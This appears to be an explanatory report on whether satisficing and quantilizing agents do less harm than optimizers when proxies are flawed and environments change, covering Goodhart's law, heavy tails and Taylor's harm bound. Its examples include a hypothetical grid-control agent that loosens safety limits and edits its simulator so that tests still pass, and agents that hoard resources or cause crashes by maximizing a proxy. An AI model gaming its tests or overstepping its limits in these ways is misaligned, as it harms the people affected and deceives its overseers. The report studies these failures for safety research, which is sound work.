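# Whether satisficing agents are safer than optimizers in nonstationary environments

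## What are satisficers, quantilizers and mild optimizers, and what counts as a changing environment?

A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option whose score reaches a set threshold. A maximizer, or optimizer, picks the option with the highest expected score. The difference matters in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, because designers can rarely write down everything they care about. The score they give a system is usually a proxy, an approximation of what they want. Some researchers think a satisficer will do less damage with a flawed proxy than a maximizer will. Some also expect satisficers to cope better in a nonstationary environment, where the results or rewards of the same action change over time.

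### Simon's case for good enough

The idea goes back to 1955, when the American economist Herbert Simon criticized "economic man" in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. Economic man is the textbook chooser who knows his options, ranks every possible outcome and computes which option leads to the best one. He must specify each outcome exactly and put a value on it, which leaves no room for unanticipated consequences. Simon saw no evidence that people do these calculations when a choice is at all complex. He proposed treating limits on computation as facts about the organism, like its top running speed, and asking what rational choice looks like within them.

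Simon's main simplification was to classify outcomes only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, with the aspiration level (another name for the threshold) as the boundary. Someone selling a house might count any price over $15,000 as satisfactory. One reason Simon gave for ignoring the difference between $16,000 and $25,000 is that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller can take the first satisfactory offer without knowing what later offers will be, but would need to know them to choose the best. A similar procedure can also greatly reduce the number of possibilities to examine. Simon tried one on two chess positions, where a sequence of sixteen moves allows about 10<sup>24</sup> variations, and needed to examine fewer than 100.

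Simon showed that a house seller's optimal threshold for accepting an offer on any given day is the price the seller can expect to get if the house does not sell that day. Computing it requires almost complete information about the distribution of offers in every later period. Past offers might supply that information in a steady market but won't in a changing one, so the optimal threshold is hardest to find in the environments this report is about. Simon's ordinary seller instead starts high and adjusts by feel, which has its own problems.

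The word "satisfice" comes from Simon's 1956 follow-up, which argued that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but do not, in general, optimize. Part of his reason was that the environments they adapt to have properties that let them choose in simpler ways. But even in biology, satisficing suits some environments better than others. *Foraging as an evidence accumulation process* explains that when food is plentiful, a forager may do better to watch for threats than to look for a richer patch, but when food is scarce, its survival depends on maximizing intake.

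Simon's argument about satisficing concerned the effort that thinking takes and the limits of knowledge, not the harm a badly chosen goal can cause. AI safety researchers use his term when discussing how to reduce that harm, and often apply it to agents with plenty of computing power.

### Three rules that share a name

In the AI literature the word covers at least three decision rules. Write $U$ for the score and $t$ for the threshold.

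- The threshold rule: accept any action with $E[U] \geq t$.
- The capped rule: choose the action that maximizes $E[\min(U, t)]$, so that anything above the threshold earns no extra credit.
- The probability rule: choose the action that maximizes $P(U \geq t)$.

A reader's comment on Stuart Armstrong's post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes a gamble that distinguishes the threshold rule from the other two. The agent's score is the number of paperclips it makes, and the threshold is 9. It can have 9 paperclips for certain or enter a lottery with a 10<sup>-100</sup> chance of 10<sup>101</sup> paperclips and nothing otherwise. The lottery is practically worthless, but its expected score is 10.

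The capped rule and the probability rule agree about the lottery, but they differ on a second choice, between 8 paperclips for certain and a coin flip for 9 or nothing.

| Rule | Sure 9 or the lottery | Sure 8 or a coin flip for 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximizer | Lottery (10 against 9) | Sure 8 (8 against 4.5) |
| Threshold rule | Either one | Neither is acceptable |
| Capped rule | Sure 9 | Sure 8 |
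| Probability rule | Sure 9 | Coin flip |

The threshold rule is indifferent in the first column because both options meet the threshold on average. The agent's choice then depends on a tie-breaker that the rule doesn't specify. People confuse these rules in practice. In the same comment thread, one reader proposed a choice between 20 paperclips for certain and a 90% chance of an astronomically large number, and was confident that a satisficer would take the 20. Another replied that it would be indifferent. With a threshold of 9, the first reader is right about the capped and probability rules, and the second is right about the threshold rule.

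Simon's 1955 procedure was stricter than the threshold rule. The chooser looks for an action whose possible outcomes are *all* satisfactory, which rules out the lottery no matter how good its average outcome is.

The rules should also be kept apart because an agent with a ceiling on its utility is still a maximizer, as *Satisficers want to become maximisers* points out. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of an AI whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. (For a score like that, with the threshold at 1, the capped rule and the probability rule coincide.) A plan with a 0.9999 chance of a pink car beats one with a 0.999 chance, and the AI can always become a little more certain. If turning all reachable matter into pink cars raises the probability slightly, that is the best plan. The threshold rule allows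 the agent to stop at, say, a 0.95 chance, but it also allows the extreme plan, because 0.99999999 is above 0.95 too.

Without a qualifier, then, "satisficer" means an agent on the threshold rule. Agents on the other two rules are maximizers with an unusual score.

### Quantilizers and penalized policies

Arbital uses "mild optimization" for the property people hoped satisficing would provide. A system with this property, asked to paint one car pink, does so and stops, without trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score. A mild optimizer is any agent whose design limits how hard it pursues its score. Satisficers are mild optimizers, as are two designs that start from ordinary behavior.

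The quantilizer is a proposal by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment. In the summary of her work in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the motivating case is an agent told to win money on the stock market, which has no regard for whether it causes a crash along the way. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution $D$ over actions, for example the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. It then picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of that distribution, with the proxy $U$ providing the ranking. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the formal version, which comes to this:

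$$Q_q(a) = \begin{cases} D(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q \text{ of } D \text{ by } U \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An action that straddles the cutoff gets the remaining probability. With 100 equally likely actions and $q = 0.1$, each of the ten highest-scoring actions gets a probability of one tenth. At $q = 1$ the agent samples from the base distribution $D$. As $q$ shrinks toward zero, the agent becomes a maximizer over the actions that have some probability under $D$.

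MIRI presents quantilization as a formalization of satisficing, but a satisficer's threshold is an absolute score, while a quantilizer's is a rank. This difference matters when the environment changes. If every option gets worse, a satisficer may find nothing acceptable, but a quantilizer that draws from the top tenth of options will still have some to choose from, however bad they have become.

The other design keeps the maximizing but charges the agent for straying from a base policy $\pi_0$:

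$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; E_{a \sim \pi}[U(a)] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new policy's probabilities differ from the original ones, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for that difference. The solution multiplies each action's original probability by $e^{U(a)/\beta}$ and rescales so the total is 1. It is closely related to the methods that Carey describes as weighted sums of optimization and imitation.

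The two designs can behave quite differently when one action scores far above the rest. Suppose one of the 100 equally likely actions in the earlier example scores $10\beta$ above the other 99, which all tie. The penalized policy puts more than 99% of its probability on that action, while the 0.1-quantilizer puts 10% on it. Which is better depends on whether the high score reflects a real discovery or an error in the proxy.

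Both designs inherit the flaws of their base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the appeal of quantilizing with a heap of apples. If only one is rotten, a random pick is very likely fine, even though nobody has inspected each apple. The paper leaves open where such a trusted heap would come from. A changing environment makes this problem worse, because a base distribution built from past behavior reflects what was ordinary at the time.

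### Measuring the shortfall

Comparing these agents requires a measure of what the designer wants. Carey writes this as $U^* = U + I$, where $U$ is the explicit reward that the agent sees and $I$ is an implicit remainder that it does not. In one of his test tasks, a car sits between two hills and the designer wants it to reach the finish line quickly, but the proxy $U$ rewards being far to the right. A trained agent parked on the right-hand hill, scoring high on $U$ but poorly on $U^*$.

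Regret is the shortfall in the score itself. Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, study agents that choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. Ordinary regret adds up, round by round, the gap $R^* - R_t$ between the best option's expected reward and the reward the agent got, giving later rounds less weight if the problem is time-sensitive. They also define a satisficing regret, which adds up $R^* - D - R_t$, where $D$ is a fixed allowance for falling short of the best option (a number here, not the base distribution).

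Their environment stays fixed, so $R^*$ is a single number. In a changing environment the best option can differ from one moment to the next, and the two measures become

$$\text{dynamic regret} = \sum_t \left(\mu^*_t - \mu_t(a_t)\right), \qquad \text{satisficing regret} = \sum_t \max\left(0,\; t_0 - \mu_t(a_t)\right)$$

where $\mu_t(a_t)$ is the expected reward of the chosen action at time $t$, $\mu^*_t$ is the best available at that time, and $t_0$ is the threshold. This satisficing regret departs from Russo and Van Roy in two respects. The threshold is an absolute level instead of a distance from the best, and a surplus in one round cannot make up for a shortfall in another.

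Suppose option A gives a reward of 7 per round, option B gives 10, and the threshold is 6. A satisficer that chooses A for 100 rounds has a dynamic regret of 300 and a satisficing regret of zero. If A then drops to 5 and the agent takes 20 rounds to notice, its dynamic regret rises to 400 and its satisficing regret to 20. The agent did badly from the start by the dynamic measure but almost perfectly by the satisficing one, so anyone who claims that satisficers "lose less" in a changing world needs to state which measure they are using.

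### What can change

Four things can change around an agent, such as one that orders stock for a grocery chain. This agent is scored on weekly profit, but its owners want profit that comes from satisfied customers.

- How actions lead to results. A supplier that used to deliver in two days now takes two weeks, so the same order leaves the shelves empty.
- What is rewarded. The owners start to deduct the cost of discarded food from the score.
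- Which situations arise. The chain opens a shop beside a stadium, and the agent faces match-day demand that it has rarely seen. Orders and deliveries work as they always did.
- How well the proxy tracks what the owners want. Stale food used to cost the chain money because unhappy customers went to a rival. The rival closes, and selling stale food becomes profitable.

Real events often mix these. The rival's closure, for example, also changes what happens when the agent orders cheap stock. A failing proxy is especially awkward because it may not show up as a drop in the score. Late deliveries lower profit, so an agent that monitors its score can react, but the stale food raises profit. An agent that looks only at its score will not notice the problem, whichever decision rule it follows. Neither kind of regret will reflect the problem either if it is calculated from proxy rewards.

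The speed of change matters too. An abrupt change, such as a supplier's bankruptcy, can make a comfortably acceptable option useless overnight, while drift gradually reduces its margin above the threshold. If an option scores 12 against a threshold of 9 and loses 0.1 a week, it stays acceptable for 30 weeks, but an option that scored 9.2 when the agent accepted it lasts only two. Satisficers are therefore not necessarily robust, because an agent that takes the first acceptable option may end up with a thin margin. The argument for satisficing has to be that top-scoring options depend more finely on current conditions than merely good ones do, and so tend to decline faster, which is only sometimes true.

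An environment can change after training but before use, or during use. In the first case, an agent that no longer learns will keep behaving as it was trained to, so the outcome depends on how well that behavior carries over to the new conditions. In the second case, an agent that is still learning can search again once it detects the change, so the outcome depends on how quickly it detects the change and how much it loses by searching. A method can do well in one of these settings and badly in the other.

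### Two claims

The case for mild optimizers combines two claims. The harm claim is that a mild optimizer with a flawed proxy does less damage to $U^*$, what people actually care about, than a maximizer with the same proxy. The robustness claim is that a mild optimizer keeps working better after the environment changes, which engineers and learning theorists usually measure by the score.

An agent can be harmless and still perform badly when its environment changes. Suppose the grocery agent is a quantilizer that draws on human buyers' past orders, all placed when delivery took two days. If delivery slows to two weeks, the agent keeps placing orders that look sensible but arrive too late. The shops run short, which annoys the owners but does no serious harm. MIRI acknowledges that agents that avoid extraordinary strategies give up some of the benefits of a very capable system along with the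 risks. After the environment changes, an extraordinary strategy may be the one needed.

An agent can also be both robust and harmful. If the grocery agent used the probability rule with a modest profit target, it might buy up warehouse space, lock every supplier into exclusive contracts and hoard stock against shortages, all to be as sure as possible of meeting the target. Hardly any change in the market would then make it miss the target, but these precautions would harm everyone else.

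When an agent pursues a wrong proxy, robustness can make the harm worse, because an agent that adapts to changed conditions keeps pursuing the wrong goal, whereas one that breaks down stops.

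## Why might weaker optimization do less harm when the goal is wrong?

The main reason to expect less harm from a mild optimizer is Goodhart's law. Its usual wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Teaching to the test is a common example, but picking the option with the highest score is enough to cause the problem, even if no one cheats.

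### Selecting for errors

Write the proxy as the true value plus an error:

$$U = U^* + X$$

An agent that picks the plan with the highest $U$ from a thousand tends to find one with a high $U^*$. But the agent sees only the sum of $U^*$ and the error $X$, so a plan can also rank first because its $X$ is high. The winner's $U$ therefore usually overstates its $U^*$, even if the errors average zero over all thousand plans. Comparing more plans typically makes the winner's error larger.

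So far this makes the agent overoptimistic, but not necessarily harmful. Suppose the true value $U^*$ and the error $X$ are independent, both follow bell curves, and $U^*$ has four times the variance of $X$. A plan that scores 10 points above average then has an expected true value 8 points above average, and one that scores 20 above has an expected true value 16 above. Harder selection therefore keeps raising the expected true value, by 80% of the increase in score. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, showed that for bell curves the true value keeps rising even if the error is correlated with it, provided the true value varies more than the error does. They call this case benign, although the correlation between proxy and true value among the top-scoring options still shrinks to zero as selection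 gets harder.

Heavy-tailed errors are more dangerous. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial returns have heavy tails, while human heights have light ones. When two quantities that follow bell curves add up to something very large, both are probably fairly large. If one has a much heavier tail, the large sum most likely comes from an enormous value of that quantity alone. So when the error has the much heavier tail, a very high score is evidence of a huge error and provides almost no information about $U^*$.

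El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyzed a case where the true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the proxy's error follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. As selection gets stricter, the expected true value first rises, then drops sharply to what it would be with no selection. Their rule of thumb is that selection can backfire when the fraction selected is smaller than $\sqrt{1/\rho^2 - 1}$, where $\rho$ is the overall correlation between proxy and true value. This limit is the top 49% for a correlation of 0.9 and about 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

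These numbers depend heavily on the tails of the distributions. For bell-curve errors and a correlation of 0.99, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formula implies that the proxy stays informative down to roughly the top one in 50 billion. Problems can also start late when both the true value and the error have power-law tails, even if the true value's tail is thinner. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, problems start around the top one in four million, whereas the rule of thumb predicts about one in 256.

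### Which regime is the usual one?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, sort these results into regimes.

| Regime | Tail of the error, relative to the true value | Effect of harder selection on true value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benign | Lighter | Keeps raising it |
| Weak | Heavier | Stops helping |
| Strong | Much heavier | Lowers it, in some cases without limit |

They argue that the strong regime is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy ignores. They also argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, since measuring the error's tail would require writing down the true goal, which designers can't do. They conclude that developers need to limit optimization as a matter of principle. The argument about the breaking point is more convincing than the one about the default,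 because the number of dimensions a proxy ignores doesn't show how often extreme errors occur along them.

The direct evidence on tails is limited but mildly reassuring. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examined two reward models, which are systems trained on human judgments to score a language model's answers. They scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 texts from a chat model, and also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. One test was ambiguous, but overall the scores looked light-tailed, which suggests light-tailed errors. However, both reward models were small, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

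Their theorems also apply fairly directly to satisficers. They study the average true value of all options that score above a threshold $t$, which they note could model a satisficer that picks acceptable actions at random. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising $t$ without limit returns the average true value to its level with no threshold. If the error is independent and light-tailed enough, and the true value has no upper bound, raising $t$ increases the average true value without limit. So a satisficer with a very high threshold can select for errors much as a maximizer does, while a low threshold gives up true value without preventing any harm when errors are light-tailed.

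Penalizing distance from a base policy, the other mild design, works less well when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues proved that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high proxy score while barely diverging from the base. Such a policy behaves like the base nearly all the time but very rarely takes an action whose score is far too high. Capping the score removes the reward for such actions, but it also removes useful incentives when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with clipped profits has no incentive to pursue gains or prevent losses beyond the clipping limits.

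"Catastrophic Goodhart" in that paper means getting no more true value than the base policy, which wastes effort but is not a disaster. Selection makes the outcome worse than that when the error depends on the true value in such a way that the worst options are overestimated the most. Light tails do not protect against this. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed an example in which the true value falls to its minimum, and falls faster when the error's tail is lighter.

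Dependence of this kind is probably common. Earlier experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues found that performance declines when training pushes too hard on a reward model. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence explains the decline, because the tails they measured were light. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a likely mechanism, in which strong optimization moves a language model toward outputs that were scarce in the evaluator's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, which have probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. The proxy is positively correlated with real acceptability across the three, but it scores the rare, bad output highest, so optimization shifts probability toward that output.

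An agent can also make very bad outcomes more likely by changing its surroundings. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system whose users' tastes drift toward whatever they have already seen. The proxy underestimated this drift but otherwise matched the true goal, and the two had a correlation of 0.8. The best of 100,000 candidate algorithms scored 56,539 on the true goal, but the one with the highest proxy score scored only 986 on it.

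### How much would a safe proxy have to contain?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a designer would need to fix the proxy instead of restraining the agent. In their model, an environment determines how likely each outcome is under each policy, and the true reward of an outcome lies between −1 and 1. The designer supplies a proxy reward for outcomes without knowing which environment the agent will face. The agent knows the environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

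They define catastrophe using two baselines:

- The *contemporary value* $V_0$ is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the true reward. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.
- The *primordial value* $\bar V$ is the best expected true reward from fully optimizing a reward function that has nothing to do with the true one. A superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. The paper takes this value to be close to zero and far below $V_0$.

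The safety threshold $V^\dagger$ is at most $V_0$ and at least half a standard deviation above $\bar V$, where the standard deviation $\bar\sigma$ measures how much the true reward varies under the unrelated goal. Performance below $V^\dagger$ counts as catastrophic. By this definition, an agent that does nothing clever is safe, and only a competent agent can cause a catastrophe. The paper's example is a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and earns reward for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass.

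Theorem 1 gives the minimum amount of information $B$, in bits, that the proxy must carry about the true reward if a full-strength maximizer is to stay above the threshold:

$$B \;\geq\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}} \; d\!\left(V^\dagger \,\middle\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\right), \qquad d(a\|b) = a\log_2\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

The factor $d$ grows as safe outcomes become harder to find by luck. With $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2 = 0.01$, it is about 2.3 bits. In each environment it might face, a capable agent has some highest probability of bringing about a given outcome. The attainability $p_{\text{att}}$ is the average of that probability over the environments, for the outcome where the average is highest. The bound is under 5 bits if $p_{\text{att}}$ is one half, and about 2.3 billion bits if it is one in a billion.

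The attainability factor $1/p_{\text{att}}$ appears because the designer has to plan for outcomes that turn out to be unreachable. Ranking one safe, reachable outcome at the top would be enough if the designer knew exactly what the agent could reach, but without that knowledge the designer also needs to rank fallbacks. Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which every outcome carries one of $L$ labels and only the outcomes with one randomly chosen label are reachable. The maximizer takes the top-ranked outcome with that label, so the proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in each of the $L$ groups, which takes $L$ times as much information.

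This bears on changing environments, even though the model's environment stays fixed once the agent starts, because a long deployment in a changing world resembles a series of draws from the possible environments. Each change makes new outcomes reachable, so the proxy's scores for those outcomes start to matter when they may never have mattered before. The grocery agent's proxy was wrong about stale food all along, but the mistake was harmless until the rival closed. After such a change, a maximizer picks the outcome with the new top score, while a milder agent may pick it but isn't certain to.

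The bound gives enormous totals for the coding agent because Marklund and colleagues suppose that specifying one outcome takes terabytes and that the designer needs millions or billions of fallbacks. But the number of bits needed to identify *some* safe outcome depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one in full. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, about 7 bits are enough. The terabyte figure therefore assumes that safe outcomes are extremely rare. Without that assumption, the 2.3 billion bits in the earlier example come to about 300 megabytes, which is a lot of human feedback but not obviously out of reach.

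The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one kind of blackout is bad learns nothing about another. Theorem 2 relaxes this a little by grouping outcomes into cells with identical rewards, so that the agent generalizes perfectly within a cell but not at all between cells. The bound has the same form, but it uses the attainability of a cell instead of a single outcome. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps, but their argument treats all outcomes in a cell as reachable or unreachable together. Suppose instead that a cell contains ten million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being reachable. The agent can then almost certainly reach at least one of them, and the attainability factor drops from a million to about one.

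Real cases presumably lie somewhere in between. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) starts from the opposite expectation and treats alignment as a problem of generalizing across proxies. A learner trains on some of a family of proxies, each with its own threshold for acceptable loss, and is then tested on proxies it hasn't seen. How well systems can generalize in this way is an empirical question, and the answer affects the size of the bound more than anything in the proof does.

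### A safe amount of pressure exists, but where?

The second half of the argument concerns what an agent can do with a poor proxy. Marklund and colleagues use the divergence penalty to keep the agent close to a base policy that picks evenly among the best uninformed policies. The optimization pressure $\lambda$ is the inverse of the penalty strength $\beta$. Theorem 3, called Goldilocks' Law, states that for any information budget above zero, there is a proxy within the budget and a pressure $\lambda > 0$ at which the agent's expected true reward exceeds $V_0$. This requires only that some of those uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others.

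This result supports mild optimization in principle, because an agent with very little information about human preferences can still do better than one that doesn't optimize at all. But it shows only that a suitable $\lambda$ and a suitable proxy exist. It gives no way to find that $\lambda$, and the designer may have a different proxy. The result also concerns the average outcome, so it sets no limit on the chance of a very bad one.

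Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer a partial answer to the problem of finding the pressure. Their setup is close to that of Marklund and colleagues, but with bell-curve rewards and a proxy learned from $M$ comparisons between pairs of responses. If $K$ is the divergence allowed from the base policy, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of true reward, and $p$ the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt, then no policy can gain more than

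$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Divergence beyond roughly $\log(pM)$ brings no benefit and risks overoptimization. The safe amount of divergence therefore grows very slowly, and ten times as much data adds only about 2.3 to it. An experiment tested the predicted dependence on data by using a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the "true" judge and training smaller proxies on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The peak true reward followed the predicted curve closely, with an $R^2$ between about 0.95 and 0.99.

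However, they found each peak by consulting the true judge, which a designer can't do. They also assume light-tailed rewards, so Maier and colleagues could fairly reply that the breaking point remains unknown when the tails are unknown. A change in the environment plausibly lowers $p$, because old comparisons cover less of what the agent now faces. If so, an amount of optimization pressure that was safe at first can become excessive even if the agent doesn't change.

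### One wrong setting at a railway junction

A natural response is to test the agent's values thoroughly before letting it optimize. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, examine how strict such a test would have to be. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimizing it harder and harder drives human value to its lowest possible level, whichever optimization method the agent uses.

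In a world with finitely many states, none of which humans consider perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass the test unless the test forbids even one wrong state. If humans consider some states perfect, the test can allow more disagreement, because a catastrophic proxy then has to be wrong about all of those states and one more. In a continuous world, a catastrophic proxy can pass any test that allows some disagreement, however little. The proof constructs one by adding a spike to the human value function at the worst state, so that the agent values that state most. The spike can be made narrow enough to keep the disagreement within the test's limit.

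An agent taught everything humans care about can still have the wrong goal, because it may weigh those things differently than humans do. A restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may find it best to sacrifice satisfaction completely.

These results show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and concede that the spike is not a natural construction. They still take the results as a reason to look at designs that limit optimization, such as quantilizers.

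Their simplest example makes it possible to compare the decision rules. Two trains approach a junction, and an agent controls a switch for each.

| Setting | Human value | Agent's value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three settings out of four. To see the effect of a change, suppose a mechanical lock at first prevents turning both trains, and someone later removes it. The quantilizer uses $q = 0.5$ and a uniform base distribution over the available settings. The satisficer picks at random among the settings that meet its threshold of 0.65.

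| Rule | Human value with the lock | Human value without it | Chance of a crash without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximizer | 0.9 | 0 | 100% |
| Quantilizer | 0.83 | 0.45 | 50% |
| Satisficer | 0.8 | 0.53 | 33% |
| Blind choice | 0.67 | 0.5 | 25% |

With the lock in place, the maximizer performs best of the four agents, and the mistaken value it assigns to a crash has no effect. Once the lock is gone, it crashes the trains every time. Both mild agents lose less when the lock is removed and do better than the maximizer afterwards.

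But the quantilizer now does worse than choosing blindly, and the satisficer does only slightly better. The satisficer crashes more often than blind choice, and its average is higher only because it never picks the setting worth 0.4. Its lead also depends on the threshold: at 0.8 its average drops to 0.45, and at 0.95 it crashes every time. A penalized policy that starts from an even chance of each setting does worse than blind choice at every level of pressure, because the agent's values and the human values are slightly negatively correlated over the four settings. Goldilocks' Law doesn't rule this out, since it guarantees only that some proxy would work. Leaving both switches alone would have given 0.9 throughout.

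This is a harsh test because, with only four settings, one bad setting is a large share of the options. A junction with ten switches has 1,024 settings. Suppose 300 of them meet the threshold and the agent's only mistake is to rate one setting that causes a crash above all the others. A satisficer that picks at random among the settings it rates acceptable then crashes about once in 300 tries, while the maximizer crashes every time. Picking at random is much safer when few options are rated acceptable by mistake, but a change in the environment can alter that proportion without any visible change in the score.

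## How does a quantilizer limit harm, and does the limit survive a change in the environment?

Picking at random among high-scoring options is safe only if few of them are bad, and a designer usually can't count the bad ones. The harm a quantilizer's base distribution does on its own is easier to estimate, and Jessica Taylor proved that the quantilizer's expected harm is at most a fixed multiple of it.

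### A cap on every action

Because a $q$-quantilizer draws only from the top fraction $q$ of its base distribution $D$, it takes no action more than $1/q$ times as often as the base does:

$$Q_q(a) \leq \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

Let $c(a) \geq 0$ be the hidden cost of an action, meaning the harm that the proxy leaves out. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives Taylor's limit:

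$$E_{Q_q}[c] \;\leq\; \frac{1}{q}\, E_D[c]$$

A 0.1-quantilizer's expected harm is at most 10 times the base distribution's, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times. This limit holds even if the proxy ranks the worst actions first, because the derivation doesn't use the proxy's scores. The quantilizer reaches the limit in that case, as it did at the four-setting railway junction, where the 0.5-quantilizer crashed the trains exactly twice as often as random choice did.

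Suppose one in a million of a human operator's decisions leads to disaster. A 0.001-quantilizer based on that operator causes a disaster at most once in a thousand decisions. If the operator's rate were one in a thousand, the limit would be 100% and therefore useless to the designer.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy offers a better trade-off between score and worst-case harm. Suppose a strategy takes some action 50 times as often as the base does. If all the hidden harm comes from that action, the strategy causes 50 times the base's expected harm, which is as bad as the worst case for a 0.02-quantilizer. (If a strategy takes an action the base never takes, its harm relative to the base has no limit.) Among the strategies that respect a cap of $1/q$, the quantilizer has the highest expected score because it fills the top-ranked actions up to the cap and ignores the rest.

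The penalized policy has no such fixed cap. In the earlier example with 100 equally likely actions, it made one action nearly 100 times as likely. Carey points out a worse problem with methods that add an imitation bonus to the proxy and then choose a single action. When actions form a continuum, each action has probability zero under the base, so these methods have no limit on their losses.

### When the proxy misses benefits too

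Taylor's limit covers hidden costs, but a proxy can also miss benefits. Carey extended the theory to these cases by asking how large the implicit reward $I$, the part of the true reward that the proxy omits, can be in each direction. He assumes that $I$ averages at least $-k$ over the demonstrations. The idea is that a teacher may leave a requirement out of the score, but then has to demonstrate it. Under that assumption, the strategy with the best guarantee depends on the range of $I$:

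| Range of the implicit reward | Best guarantee | Guaranteed true reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never above 0 | Quantilizer | $E_{Q_q}[U] - k/q$ |
| Never above $c$ | Quantilizer | $E_{Q_q}[U] - k/q - c(1-q)/q$ |
| Never below $-c$ | Optimizer or imitator, whichever is higher | $\max U - c$ or $E_D[U] - k$ |
| No limit either way | Imitator | $E_D[U] - k$ |

The second row has an extra term because benefits and harms can cancel out in the base. Suppose 90% of ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 1 and 10% have a hidden harm of 9. The average is zero, so the demonstrations look harmless. If the proxy ranks the harmful tenth first, a 0.1-quantilizer causes a harm of 9 every time. MIRI lists this as a known weakness of quantilizers, which do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad.

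In the third row, the hidden loss has a maximum, but hidden benefits can be arbitrarily large. We can then infer little about the top-ranked actions from the average over the demonstrations, because large benefits from other actions could offset any harm from these. Suppose the best action scores 10, the quantilizer averages 8, the base averages 4, and $k$ is 1. If the hidden loss can't exceed 3, the optimizer guarantees 7, the quantilizer 5 and the imitator 3. If the loss can reach 20, the guarantees are −10, −12 and 3, respectively. The quantilizer doesn't have the best guarantee in either case.

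The first row is plausible for a narrow task whose side effects are mostly bad, such as painting a car. Decisions with far-reaching consequences look more like the last row, where only pure imitation has a guarantee. Quantilizing is therefore harder to justify for high-stakes decisions, where people most want a limit on harm.

### The limit moves with the base

Taylor's limit on a quantilizer's expected harm is a multiple of the expected harm of its base distribution in the current environment. If the base distribution's expected harm is 0.01, a 0.1-quantilizer's is at most 0.1. If the environment changes so that the same ordinary actions cause an average harm of 0.2, the limit rises to 2, even though the agent and its base distribution have not changed.

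A change in the score does less damage. Suppose 2% of the grocery chain's past orders were for nearly expired food, and the rival's closure moves these orders from the bottom of the ranking to the top. A maximizer may now place only such orders, while a 0.1-quantilizer places them at most 20% of the time. If each order is as harmful as before, the limit on harm stays the same, although the harm the agent does may rise from well below the limit to the limit itself. Quantilizing therefore makes an agent more robust in that it caps the harm from any change in the scores, provided that ordinary actions remain about as safe as they were.

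When ordinary actions become more dangerous, the guaranteed reward falls further if $q$ is small. Suppose actions drawn from the base distribution have proxy scores spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the proxy never underestimates the true reward. The top fraction $q$ of these actions has an average proxy score of $10 - 5q$, so their expected true reward is at least $10 - 5q - k/q$, where $k$ is the average amount by which the proxy overestimates the true reward across the base distribution.

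| $q$ | Guarantee when $k = 0.01$ | Guarantee when $k = 0.2$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 8.95 | −10.05 |
| 0.045 | 9.55 | 5.33 |
| 0.2 | 8.95 | 8.00 |
| 1 (imitation) | 4.99 | 4.80 |

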